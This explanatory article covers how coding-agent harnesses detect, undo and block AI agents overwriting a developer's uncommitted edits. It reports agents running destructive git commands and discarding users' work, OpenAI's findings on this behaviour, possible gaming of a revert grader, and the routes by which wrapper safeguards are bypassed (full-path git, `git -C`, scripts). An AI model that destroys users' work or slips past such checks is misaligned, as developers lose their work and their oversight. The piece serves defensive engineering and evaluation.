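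Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, gained a check like this in late 2025. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* made the edit tool reject a write if the file's modification time differs at all from the one stored at the last read. Zed treats any difference as an edit by somebody else, though a change to the system clock can also cause one. The tool stores the new time after each successful edit, so the agent's own edits don't block its next one. The check needs a stored time to compare with, so in this version it didn't cover files the agent had never read.

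Modification times cause false alarms, because cloud storage and antivirus programs can update them without altering the contents. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Claude Code therefore also compared the contents if the agent had read the whole file. It ran the check before asking the user to approve the edit, so that nobody reviewed a change that was bound to fail. It ran the check again immediately before writing, because the user might take several minutes to approve the edit and could change the file in the meantime.

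Anthropic has since loosened the rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code before version 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. It now allows the edit if the passage being replaced still matches the file exactly and unambiguously, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking permission. So if a developer edits line 80 while the agent is preparing an edit to line 40, both edits survive. The result includes a note to the model that the file contains other changes, but the agent's edit may be incompatible with them. For example, if the developer has renamed a function on line 80, the agent's edit to line 40 can still go through with the old name in it.

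The Write tool is riskier because it replaces the whole file without merging. Since version 2.1.228, newer Claude models can use it on an existing file they haven't read in the session, as long as reading the file wouldn't require permission. Unlike an edit request, which quotes the passage it replaces, a Write request contains only the new text, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model knew about the developer's lines.

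A staleness check doesn't stop an agent that rereads the file and then removes the developer's line anyway. Cursor's staff described roughly this problem when they said that the model sometimes ignores the diff of the user's manual edits.

### Text that exists only in the editor

An editor keeps an open file in a memory buffer and writes it to disk only when somebody saves. Unsaved edits are therefore missing from both the disk and git, so a check that reads only the disk detects no change and allows the agent to write.

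ADE, a development environment with its own file editor and agents, had two bugs in a new version of its Files tab that could leave an agent or a developer working from outdated text. *Fix Files v2 agent reads ignoring unsaved editor buffers* describes what happened when an agent read a file that a developer had edited but not saved. The agent received the version on disk instead of the text on the screen, and could write a wrong patch from it. *Fix Files v2 workbench overwriting disk after external edits* describes the editor continuing to show old text after an agent, a git checkout or a terminal command changed an open file on disk. Saving that text could wipe out the change.

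In *Agent edits should sync with the open editor buffer*, a Cursor user describes how to reproduce a similar loss in ten seconds. You type one character in an open file, ask the agent to edit that file, and then save. The agent reports success, but saving restores the old text. The person has unknowingly undone the agent's work, and any log of the agent's edits now lists a change that is no longer in the file. The user who described the problem asked Cursor to send agent edits through the open buffer, or at least to save the buffer first or show a warning. Cursor's staff called the problem a known pain point and gave no date for a fix.

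Feldman's change to Zed is more cautious. If the buffer has unsaved changes, the edit tool won't write to it and instructs the model to stop and ask the user to save. That protects the person's text, but a long unattended run would halt until somebody came back. An agent in a separate terminal normally can't read the editor's buffer, so a developer who uses one should save every open file before sending a prompt.

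### Snapshots for each turn

Many harnesses also save a snapshot, or checkpoint, before the agent starts on each prompt. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo* describes how three open-source agents did this, based on their source code at particular versions.

Aider uses ordinary commits. If the files in the conversation have uncommitted changes, Aider commits those before the agent starts editing, then commits the result in a separate commit. The project's history then distinguishes the developer's edits from the agent's, at least for edits the developer made before the turn. Codex made a hidden "ghost" commit before each turn. It included untracked files but left out files over 10 MiB, folders with more than 200 files, and common dependency and build folders such as `node_modules`. OpenCode keeps a second repository in a hidden folder and points it at the same project files, so its snapshots stay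 out of the project's own history.

Other products use such shadow repositories. Google's *Checkpointing* describes one for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, where the feature is off by default. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes another for the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Claude Code instead saves copies of the individual files its edit tools change. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

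A snapshot records what the files contained at one moment, but not who changed them afterwards. After each turn, the version of OpenCode that OpenOxide examined listed every file that differed from the snapshot, and it restored those files if the user reverted the turn. In the example repository, the developer raised the timeout in file B while the agent was rewriting file A. Both files would be on the list, so reverting the agent's turn would also put the timeout back to 30.

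### A log of each write

A log of the agent's own patches is more exact. For each write, the harness stores the file's contents just before the write, b, and just after it, a. The log for one file is then a series of pairs:

(b₁, a₁), (b₂, a₂), (b₃, a₃), …

The agent's changes are the differences between each b and its a. If b₂ is identical to a₁, the file is as the agent left it; if not, something other than the agent's file tools changed it. A snapshot from the start of the turn can't separate the agent's changes from the developer's when the developer edits the file during the turn.

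A session transcript often already contains much of this log, since each edit request includes the old passage and its replacement. Undoing the agent's edits means working backwards from the latest one and restoring the old passage in place of each replacement.

Some agents keep part of such a log. According to OpenOxide, Codex stored a copy of each file's contents in memory when it first encountered the file in a turn, and used that copy to show what the turn had changed. GitHub says Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, can detect a later edit by somebody else by comparing files with what Copilot last wrote to them.

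Recording every write also helps when the agent overwrites its own correct work. *Coherence Collapse*, a post for Codex users, summarises a study by Kim and colleagues. In a single benchmark run, they found five cases where an agent wrote a patch identical to the reference solution and then replaced it with a wrong one. If both edits fall within one turn, a snapshot from the start of the turn can't restore the correct patch.

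### Removing the agent's changes from one file

Suppose file A is written in Python, and lines 10 to 14 are part of the date parser:

```
10  fields = text.split("-")
11  fields = [int(f) for f in fields]
12  year, month, day = fields
13  if month > 12:
14      raise ValueError(text)
```

The agent replaces them with this:

```
10  sep = "/" if "/" in text else "-"
11  parts = [int(p) for p in text.split(sep)]
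12  day, month, year = parts
13  if year < 100:
14      year += 2000
```

The agent also changes lines 40 to 42. After the turn, the developer changes line 12 to `month, day, year = parts` and rewords an error message on line 80. The developer had edited line 60 before the session and had not committed that edit. Later, the developer decides that the agent took the wrong approach and wants its changes removed.

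| Change | Restore A from HEAD | Restore the snapshot from before the turn | Apply the agent's patch in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's line 60 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Agent's lines 40–42 | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| Agent's lines 10, 11, 13 and 14 | Undone | Undone | Stay until the developer decides |
| Developer's line 12 | Lost | Lost | Stays until the developer decides |
| Developer's line 80 | Lost | Lost | Kept |

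A patch lists the lines that a change removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. To apply it in reverse, git looks for the added lines and replaces them with the removed ones. Lines 40 to 42 match the patch because they are still as the agent left them. Lines 10 to 14 don't match because line 12 now has the developer's version instead of the agent's. By default, `git apply -R` then changes nothing, not even lines 40 to 42. With `--reject`, it undoes the agent's change to lines 40 to 42 and saves the part it couldn't undo in a `.rej` file.

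A three-way merge is easier to work with. It needs a copy of the file from before the agent's turn and another from just after it, here named `before` and `after`:

`git merge-file A after before`

This takes the changes that lead from `after` back to `before`, which amount to undoing the agent's turn, and applies them to file A as it now stands. Lines 40 to 42 return to their old text, and lines 60 and 80 keep the developer's. For lines 10 to 14, git puts both versions into the file:

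```
<<<<<<< A
sep = "/" if "/" in text else "-"
parts = [int(p) for p in text.split(sep)]
month, day, year = parts
if year < 100:
    year += 2000
=======
fields = text.split("-")
fields = [int(f) for f in fields]
year, month, day = fields
if month > 12:
    raise ValueError(text)
>>>>>>> before
```

Authorship alone can't determine what to do with line 12. Keeping the developer's line and restoring the four around it would break the program, because `parts` would no longer exist. Restoring the original line would work but would discard a person's edit. The developer would probably accept that, since the correction only makes sense inside the agent's parser. But if the developer had used line 12 to fix a bug that the original code also had, they would want to carry the fix over. The harness can't distinguish these cases from the text, so it has to ask the developer.

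As with merged branches, the tests should run again even if there is no conflict. If the developer's new line 80 calls a helper function that the agent added in lines 40 to 42, undoing those lines makes line 80 fail.

`git merge-file` needs a copy of the file as the agent left it. A harness that saves a snapshot only before each prompt doesn't have one, because by the next prompt the file already includes the developer's edits to lines 12 and 80.

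### What each product's undo removes

The next table shows what would happen to two of the developer's edits if the agent had changed only file A. The developer changed the timeout in file B during the turn and line 80 of file A after it. Both edits are newer than the snapshot. The rows for Aider, Codex and OpenCode are based on OpenOxide's reading of the source code. The others are based on documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and Google, and on Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*.

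| Command | Line 80 in file A | Timeout in file B |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, `/undo` | Stays, because Aider refuses to undo | Stays |
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Probably lost | Stays |
| Codex, undo from a ghost commit | Lost | Unclear |
| Copilot CLI, older `/rewind` | Lost | Lost |
| Copilot CLI, newer `/rewind` | Stays, because Copilot skips file A | Stays |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Lost | Lost |
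| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Stays | Stays |
| Kiro editor, Restore | Lost | Stays |
| OpenCode, revert | Lost | Lost |

Codex's developers chose this behaviour deliberately. Their tests included one named `undo_overwrites_manual_edits_after_turn`, which confirmed that undoing a turn also discarded any edits the user had made since. According to OpenOxide, there is no good alternative without a record of who edited each file. It isn't clear whether current versions of Codex still have the undo command. *Coherence Collapse* describes both `/undo` and `/rewind` as working features, but for `/undo` it cites a GitHub request to "bring back" undo.

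Copilot CLI has moved towards protecting the person's edits. In June 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding reverted the entire workspace, including manual edits, deleted any new files whether or not git tracked them, and could not itself be undone. GitHub then announced an experimental `/rewind` in the release notes for version 1.0.63-0 that reverts only the files Copilot changed. GitHub now says the command also skips any file that no longer matches what Copilot last wrote, but the same page still includes the old warning that rewinding reverts the whole workspace. Developers can check which behaviour they have by trying the command in a throwaway repository.

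Skipping the file is safe, but it undoes none of the agent's changes there. In the worked example, line 80 would survive, but the developer would have to remove all of the agent's changes to file A by hand. Aider's refusal has the same effect.

Gemini CLI's `/rewind` comes closest to selective reversion. According to Google's *Rewind*, the command reverts changes made by the AI's edit tools and leaves manual edits alone, but the document doesn't explain what happens when both have changed the same line. Gemini CLI also has `/restore`, which returns every project file to the snapshot, so a developer who picks the wrong command could lose their timeout edit.

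### Changes that the log misses

Agents run many shell commands, and most logs don't record how those commands change files. Anthropic says Claude Code's checkpoints don't track these changes. Kiro leaves out both these changes and those made by MCP tools (external tools that connect to an agent through a shared protocol). Qoder's rewind feature comes with a similar warning about shell commands.

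These omissions affect attribution as well as recovery. If the agent changes file A with a script, the log has no entry for that change, and the next b no longer matches the last a. A harness that attributes every such difference to the developer would protect the script's changes as the developer's own. It could take a snapshot before and after each shell command, but it would then attribute to the agent anything the developer saved while the command was running.

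_Z11, in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a session in Antigravity, Google's editor for working with agents. The agent ran a Python command that opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied about 54 files. Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The undo button had no visible effect and gave no error, so the user restored the files from git and lost their uncommitted work. A reply on Google's forum said the problem could not be reproduced and asked for logs. Nobody has established why the undo failed, but several other products' checkpoints don't cover this kind of command.

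Rewinding in Claude Code also doesn't usually undo edits made by a subagent, and Anthropic tells users to revert those with git.

Changes made by formatters and code generators belong to neither the agent nor the developer. A formatter that runs on every save may re-indent the agent's lines along with the developer's. The agent's lines then no longer match its patch, so reversing the patch fails even though nobody meant to change them. Kiro warns that restoring an older copy discards the formatter's changes and any later manual edits. A developer can avoid most of these problems by formatting the whole project and committing the result before the session, so that the formatter has little left to change.

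### Undo commands that fail

Some undo commands fail silently. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a reply on Cursor's forum confirmed a known bug in which the chat looks reverted but the files keep the agent's changes. The suggested workaround was to commit before a long session and, if the checkpoint fails, to run `git checkout -- .` or `git stash`. Stashing is better because `git checkout -- .` would also discard the developer's own unstaged edits.

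Tabnine, another coding assistant, needs git for its checkpoints. If git isn't installed, Tabnine saves no checkpoints and doesn't warn the user. Claude Code does warn users when it skips files during a restore. It skips symbolic and hard links, which make one file appear in several places. The package manager pnpm routinely creates hard links.

It is safer to copy the folder before any undo and to run `git diff` afterwards. The diff shows whether the agent's lines are gone and whether the developer's are still there.

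### Working out authorship afterwards

If nobody kept a log, some products can still help narrow down which changes the agent made. The Codex app's review pane shows all the changes git detects, including edits that Codex didn't make. OpenAI recommends the "Last turn changes" view for seeing only the changes from the latest Codex turn, which would leave out an edit the developer made yesterday.

However, the view isn't proof of who typed a line. OpenAI doesn't explain how the app decides which changes belong to a turn. If it compares each file's contents at two moments, as the Codex code that OpenOxide examined did, a line the developer typed in the same file during the turn would appear as Codex's. The view also omits changes from earlier turns, so a line missing from it wasn't necessarily written by a person.

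Researchers have tried to infer authorship from finished code, mostly in pull requests, but the signs they rely on are incomplete. *AIDev*, a public dataset of pull requests, labels 6,618 as written by people, though *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that 5.0% of these contained an explicit agent identifier. Developers can also remove an agent's signature or submit its code from their own accounts. In one disputed pull request, the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence wasn't enough to determine how the code had been produced.

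The results depend somewhat on which signs are used to identify agents' commits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined who later modifies code that agents wrote. People made 87.7% of the modifications under the main rule, but 83.7% when commits that credit an agent as co-author also counted as agent commits. When agents did modify this code, they mostly changed their own. For example, the coding agent Devin made 85 of the 88 agent modifications to code it had written. These figures cover committed code, so they don't show how often agents change a person's uncommitted lines.

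When a pull request is known to come from an agent, a classifier can identify which agent better than signatures can. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by five agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and the structure of the description. The classifier identified which agent had submitted a pull request with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that penalises both wrong identifications and missed ones. But every pull request in that test came from an agent, so the score doesn't show how well the method separates agents from people.

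*AgenTag* (2026) does try to separate them, and finds that an agent is easier to identify from how it describes a change than from the code itself. An uncommitted line in a shared folder has no description or commit message, so these methods would have very little evidence to use.

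## Instructions, approvals and blocked commands

A developer who shares a folder with the agent can still try to stop it from running `git reset --hard` there. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, and an approval prompt works only if a person reads the command and refuses it. A block requires neither, because the harness or the operating system stops the command even if the model tries to run it.

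### OpenAI's instructions to Codex

OpenAI writes instructions for each model that runs in Codex CLI and bundles them with the program (*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The version in OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (23 September 2025) warns the model that it may be in a "dirty" worktree, one with uncommitted changes. The model must never revert changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks. It should work with those changes if they are in files it has recently touched and ignore them if they are in unrelated files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed".

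By 8 October, OpenAI's prompt file (2025) also banned commands like `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user had requested or approved them. In November, *feat* (Sottiaux, 2025) added a rule against amending commits. Amending replaces the latest commit, so it could overwrite one the developer made. OpenAI's file for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2026) kept all these rules.

The instruction to stop has since become weaker. *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, which is unsigned, compares two later Codex prompts. The older one opens with the same sentence as instructions that OpenAI bundled around the release of GPT-5.4.

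| Prompt | Unexpected changes during the task | Destructive git commands |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stop at once and ask | No general ban |
| October 2025 | Stop at once and ask | Never, unless the user requests or approves them |
| Older prompt in the comparison | Stop and ask only if they directly conflict with the task | Never, unless the user requests or approves them |
| Newer prompt in the comparison | Ignore them or work with them; ask only if they make the task impossible | Never, unless the user clearly asks; if the request is ambiguous, ask first |

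All four prompts forbid reverting the user's changes, but they differ in how readily the agent interrupts its work. If the developer raises the timeout in file B while the agent is fixing the date parser, the 2025 prompts require the agent to stop and ask, while the newer prompt tells it to keep working and leave file B alone.

The wording a developer gets depends on the model as well as the date. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers GPT-5.3-Codex, still recommends instructing the agent to stop immediately. According to *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), OpenAI updated the bundled instructions again for the GPT-5.6 models. Developers who replace the instructions with their own file need to copy the rule into it.

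### Why a written rule may fail

In October 2025, a user complained in the post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* that Codex undoes other people's changes. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5-Codex had forbidden this since at least September. The post does not name a model or version, so the user may have been running a different prompt.

After Cursor's agent discarded a user's bibliography entries, Cursor's staff suggested a rule in `.cursor/rules` against running `git restore`, `git reset --hard` or `git clean` without the user's explicit confirmation. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, they said the rule is "not a guarantee, but it should reduce the chance", and gave no figure for how much it helps.

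A rule about changes "you did not make" works only if the model can identify those changes. An agent that mistakes a person's new timeout value for its own leftover edit can revert it and break the rule unintentionally. Instructions can also conflict. Under the prompt in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model should avoid ending its turn with clarifications unless it is truly blocked, but it should also stop and ask about unexpected changes.

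Zhang repeats advice from Hacker News commenters that positive instructions, such as "use git revert to undo changes", work better than prohibitions. Zhang cites no test of this, and the sample instruction file in the same article contains several prohibitions. `git revert` also wouldn't work in the example, because it undoes a commit by adding another one and can't remove an uncommitted fix. An instruction to reverse only the agent's own patch would suit the example better.

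Newer models may follow such rules more closely. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than OpenAI's earlier models and more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. This is a general description by the model's maker and doesn't measure how often the model discards a person's edits.

### What approval settings cover

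In Cursor, a developer can turn off auto-run under Settings > Agents, and the agent then asks before every terminal command.

Codex has had several approval policies. Under `untrusted`, the harness requests approval for most commands, except a short list of safe, read-only ones. Under `on-request`, commands run in a sandbox, and the model can request approval to run one outside it. OpenAI's 2025 prompt instructed the model to request approval before running any `rm` or `git reset` that the user had not asked for. This safeguard depends partly on the model following the instruction, because if it doesn't, the user may not see an approval request unless the sandbox blocks the command. Under `never`, the model can't request approval.

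The `Auto` preset in OpenAI's Codex lets the agent edit files in the working directory without approval, so the agent could overwrite file B without the developer seeing a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default settings in March 2026 required approval for every file write and shell command.

An approval prompt for `git reset --hard` doesn't necessarily show what the command would discard. The command looks the same whether the folder contains only the agent's failed fix or also a timeout the developer has just added. In Codex, the model also writes a one-sentence justification, but this won't mention the timeout if the model has overlooked it. The developer should run `git status` and `git diff` in another terminal before approving.

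### How often people catch a dangerous command

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they look closely at some requests.

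Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks each command in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers approved 800 of those 937. They stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

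The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the commands would have discarded uncommitted edits, or how often the classifier blocked harmless ones. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing auto mode as the default on several plans. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is low enough that approval prompts shouldn't be the only protection for uncommitted work.

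Many users have also turned off some approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python script can overwrite any file or run git. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

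These broad rules don't apply while auto mode is on. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the auto mode classifier also receives the output of `git status`, which shows that file B has uncommitted changes. The classifier still has to infer who made them from the rest of the session. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

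### A wrapper that checks whose changes are at risk

A wrapper script named `git`, like the one Hacker News commenters suggested for logging calls, can also refuse them. This one checks `git reset --hard`, `git restore` and `git clean`, and refuses them if the folder contains changes that are missing from a log of the agent's edits:

```
#!/bin/bash
real=/usr/bin/git
log="$HOME/.agent-writes"

risky=no
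case "$1" in
  restore|clean) risky=yes ;;
  reset) [[ " $* " == *" --hard "* ]] && risky=yes ;;
esac

if [ "$risky" = yes ]; then
  while IFS= read -r -d '' entry; do
    path="${entry:3}"
    hash=$("$real" hash-object -- "$path" 2>/dev/null)
    if ! grep -qxF -- "$hash $path" "$log"; then
      echo "Refused: $path has changes the agent did not make" >&2
      exit 1
    fi
  done < <("$real" status --porcelain -z --no-renames -uall)
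fi

exec "$real" "$@"
```

The harness has to keep the log. After each edit by the agent, it should add a line with the file's `git hash-object` hash and its path, but only if the file matched the last commit or the log just before the edit. Otherwise, a file that already contained the developer's unfinished work would count as entirely the agent's. The script also assumes that the agent runs git from the top folder of the repository.

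Suppose the agent has rewritten file A, its fix has broken more tests, and the developer hasn't changed anything. The agent runs `git reset --hard`. `git status` lists only A, and A's current hash is in the log, so the wrapper runs the real git, which restores A to its version in the last commit.

Suppose the developer has also raised the timeout in file B. `git status` lists both files. A passes the check, but the log has no line for B, so the wrapper prints "Refused: B has changes the agent did not make" and exits without changing either file. The agent can still remove its own fix by reversing its patch. Because the wrapper checks the whole folder, not just the files named in the command, it would also refuse `git restore A`, even though that command is safe here.

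Some harnesses can instead run a script, called a pre-tool hook, before each tool call. The hook can inspect file edits as well as shell commands. But if the agent runs `bash cleanup.sh`, the hook receives only that line, not the `git reset --hard` inside the file. The wrapper would catch the reset if `cleanup.sh` calls `git` by name.

### A hook that git never runs

Git has its own hooks, which are scripts it runs at certain points. Zhang recommends one called `pre-reset`, saved in `.git/hooks`, as "the most direct protection" against a hard reset. The script stops if there are uncommitted changes.

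Git has hooks such as `pre-commit`, `pre-rebase` and `pre-push`, but it has no `pre-reset` hook or any other hook that runs before a reset, a restore or a clean. Git ignores a script named `pre-reset`, so the reset goes ahead and the developer gets no warning that the protection is missing. Zhang cautions that the hook won't stop programs that use a git library, but it won't stop the ordinary `git` command either.

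Git also ignores a hook with a valid name if the file isn't executable. The safest way to test any such protection is to edit a file in a throwaway repository, run the command that should be blocked, and check whether the edit is still there.

### What blocking by command name misses

Zhang also offers a wrapper that blocks `reset`, `clean` and `rebase` by name, along with any command containing `--hard` or `--force`. The table compares it with the wrapper above for a case where the developer has changed file B and added `notes.txt`.

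| Action by the agent | Zhang's wrapper | The wrapper above |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `git restore B` | Allows | Refuses |
| `git checkout -- B` | Allows | Allows |
| `git rebase --skip` during a conflict | Refuses | Allows |
| `git -C . clean -fd` | Allows | Allows |
| `/usr/bin/git reset --hard` | Allows | Allows |
| Replacing B with `cp`, Python or a write tool | Allows | Allows |

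Adding `checkout` and `rebase` to the list would close two of these gaps. The `git -C` command gets through because both wrappers expect the subcommand to come first. Calling git by its full path bypasses both wrappers. Zhang's error message includes this workaround ("Use /usr/bin/git directly if you really need this"), which might help a person, but the agent reads it too.

Both wrappers also miss file writes that don't involve git. An agent that rebuilds B from a stale copy removes the new timeout just as a reset would. A check for stale copies can catch some overwrites made through the harness's own edit tools, but usually not those made by scripts.

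In *Codex using Python to make edits to files*, one user estimated that Codex made more than 80% of its edits through Python and Bash instead of its edit tool, `apply_patch`. The user said that telling Codex to use the tool helped only occasionally. In its newer prompt, OpenAI tells the model to use `apply_patch` for manual edits. If the model complies, more edits go through a tool that the harness can check.

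An operating-system sandbox can block a write from any program, but it has to be configured to protect the right files. In its `workspace-write` mode, Codex can edit files in the folder it starts in and any others the user adds, and needs approval to edit elsewhere. Starting it in a subfolder therefore protects the rest of the repository, but not a settings file in the same subfolder as the date parser.

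When an agent needs access to files, the harness can save a copy of them before every shell command and file write. This avoids having to maintain a list of dangerous commands. `git stash create` saves uncommitted changes to tracked files without altering the folder, and `git stash store` adds the result to the stash list. Untracked files need a separate copy.

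## Training and testing models to preserve a person's work

Blocked commands and approval prompts limit what a model can do in a shared folder, but the model may still try to discard somebody's edits. A company that trains its own models can train them to avoid this. OpenAI describes one such effort in its system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that it publishes with new models.

The effort began when OpenAI observed that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a run, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI gives `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and forced pushes as examples of dangerous operations, and warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to them.

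This finding helps in judging whether lost edits are accidents. In most of the reported cases, the agent seems to have discarded its own failed work and the person's edit along with it. If that were the whole explanation, agents should attempt a reset about as often whether or not a person had edited anything. Interference would explain the difference, but the person's edit may instead have broken the agent's tests, making a reset look like the quickest way to finish the task. Or the agent may have mistaken the unfamiliar lines for its own failed attempt, as agents often did in the study of shared codebases. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect and doesn't identify the cause.

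### A simulated user in training

When a coding model trains by reinforcement learning, a grader scores each complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, often by running tests.

If nobody else edits the repository during training, the model is unlikely to learn to be careful with `git reset --hard`. Even if somebody does, a grader that runs only the date test gives the same reward whether the timeout in file B ends up at 30 or 60.

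For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user that made conflicting edits during the rollouts, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but a simple version shows why the size of the reward matters. Suppose the model earns 1 for completing the task and a bonus b for leaving the user's edits in place. Let p be its chance of completing the task if it resets the folder first, and q its chance if it works around the edits. The expected rewards are then:

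- reset the folder: p
- work around the edits: q + b

Resetting the user's edit earns the model more reward than keeping it whenever p − q > b, where p is the expected task reward after resetting, q is the expected task reward with the edit kept, and b is the bonus for keeping it. If the edit makes the task harder, p might be 0.9 and q might be 0.6, and resetting would still earn more with any bonus below 0.3. With no bonus, resetting earns more whenever p is even slightly higher than q.

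Impact penalties are hard to apply in a repository because it has no record of who wrote what. This kind of training avoids the problem by using a program to simulate the user, so the grader can have an exact list of the user's edits.

How well this training works depends a lot on what the grader counts as a revert. If it only checks that the user's line is still there, a model could leave `timeout = 60` in file B and set the value back to 30 in the code that reads it. A model could also earn the bonus by never reverting anything, including its own mistakes. OpenAI doesn't describe how it guarded against either problem.

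### How well the models leave edits alone

To check whether the training had worked, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores in this table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
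| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |

If the score is the share of runs without a destructive action, GPT-5.3-Codex took a destructive action in 12% of runs, down from 24% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The later models stayed close to 12%.

The improvement could come from training with the simulated user, from prompting, or from both. OpenAI added instructions to Codex CLI at the same time, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that OpenAI ran its earlier evaluations with extra prompting designed to prevent overwrites. OpenAI hasn't published scores that separate the effects of training and prompting.

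GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI trained them to avoid overwriting a user's work without the extra prompting, partly so they could work more independently. The company also began reporting how often a model completed the task correctly without overwriting anything.

| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness |
|---|---|---|
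| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score is more informative, because a model that stops at the first unexpected change could score well on avoidance without finishing the task. If these scores are also shares of runs, GPT-5.5 left the user's changes alone but failed the task in 44% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 39%. Some of those failures were probably unrelated to the user's changes, since OpenAI chose challenging tasks.

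OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. Sol failed in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Removing the cautious prompt might explain the difference, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 still had that prompt in this comparison. The July scores also aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in its own card and 0.88 here, and OpenAI now describes the user's changes as "adversarially injected", meaning placed where the model is likely to go wrong.

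### Undoing only the agent's own work

Agents sometimes have to revert changes because developers ask them to. OpenAI writes that destructive actions can be particularly common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a folder that users or other agents are still changing. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. OpenAI calls that work "implicit", which suggests that the agent isn't told about it.

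In the example repository, this would be like asking the agent, after an hour of edits to the date parser, to remove everything it has done. The parser should return to its old text, the timeout should stay at 60, and `notes.txt` should still exist.

OpenAI reports two scores for this test, "perfect reversion" and "user work preserved", but doesn't define them. On the most natural reading, they would treat the agent's possible responses like this:

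| What the agent does | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs `git reset --hard` | No | No |
| Changes nothing | No | Yes |
| Removes some of its own edits and nothing else | No | Yes |
| Removes all of its own edits and nothing else | Yes | Yes |

The results up to GPT-5.4 Thinking were low, and the ranking differs from the one for avoidance. OpenAI later added GPT-5.5.

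| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best avoidance score of the first three models but came last on both of these measures. This is likely because its training with a simulated user taught it to leave edits alone during other work, which a model can learn just by reverting less. When somebody tells it to revert, it has to identify which changes are its own.

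The preservation score of 0.08 supports this explanation. A model that refused to revert anything would have preserved the user's work every time, so the low score suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex did revert changes, including the user's. Avoiding reverts and distinguishing the user's work from the model's own therefore seem to be separate abilities. A team that chooses a model by its avoidance score may still lose edits when someone asks the model to undo something.

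Long runs make it harder to keep track of who wrote what. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex uses compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a session so the model can keep working. If the shortened version leaves out which lines the model changed, the model can't recover that information from `git diff`. It is unknown whether this caused errors in the test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models had a log of their own writes.

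If the scores are shares of runs and every perfect reversion also preserves the user's work, GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking mostly at finishing the clean-up. The share of runs in which the model spared the user's work but failed to restore everything else correctly fell from 35% to 5%, while the share in which it damaged the user's work fell only from 47% to 43%. These percentages would mean something else if OpenAI instead averaged the proportion of lines or files that survived.

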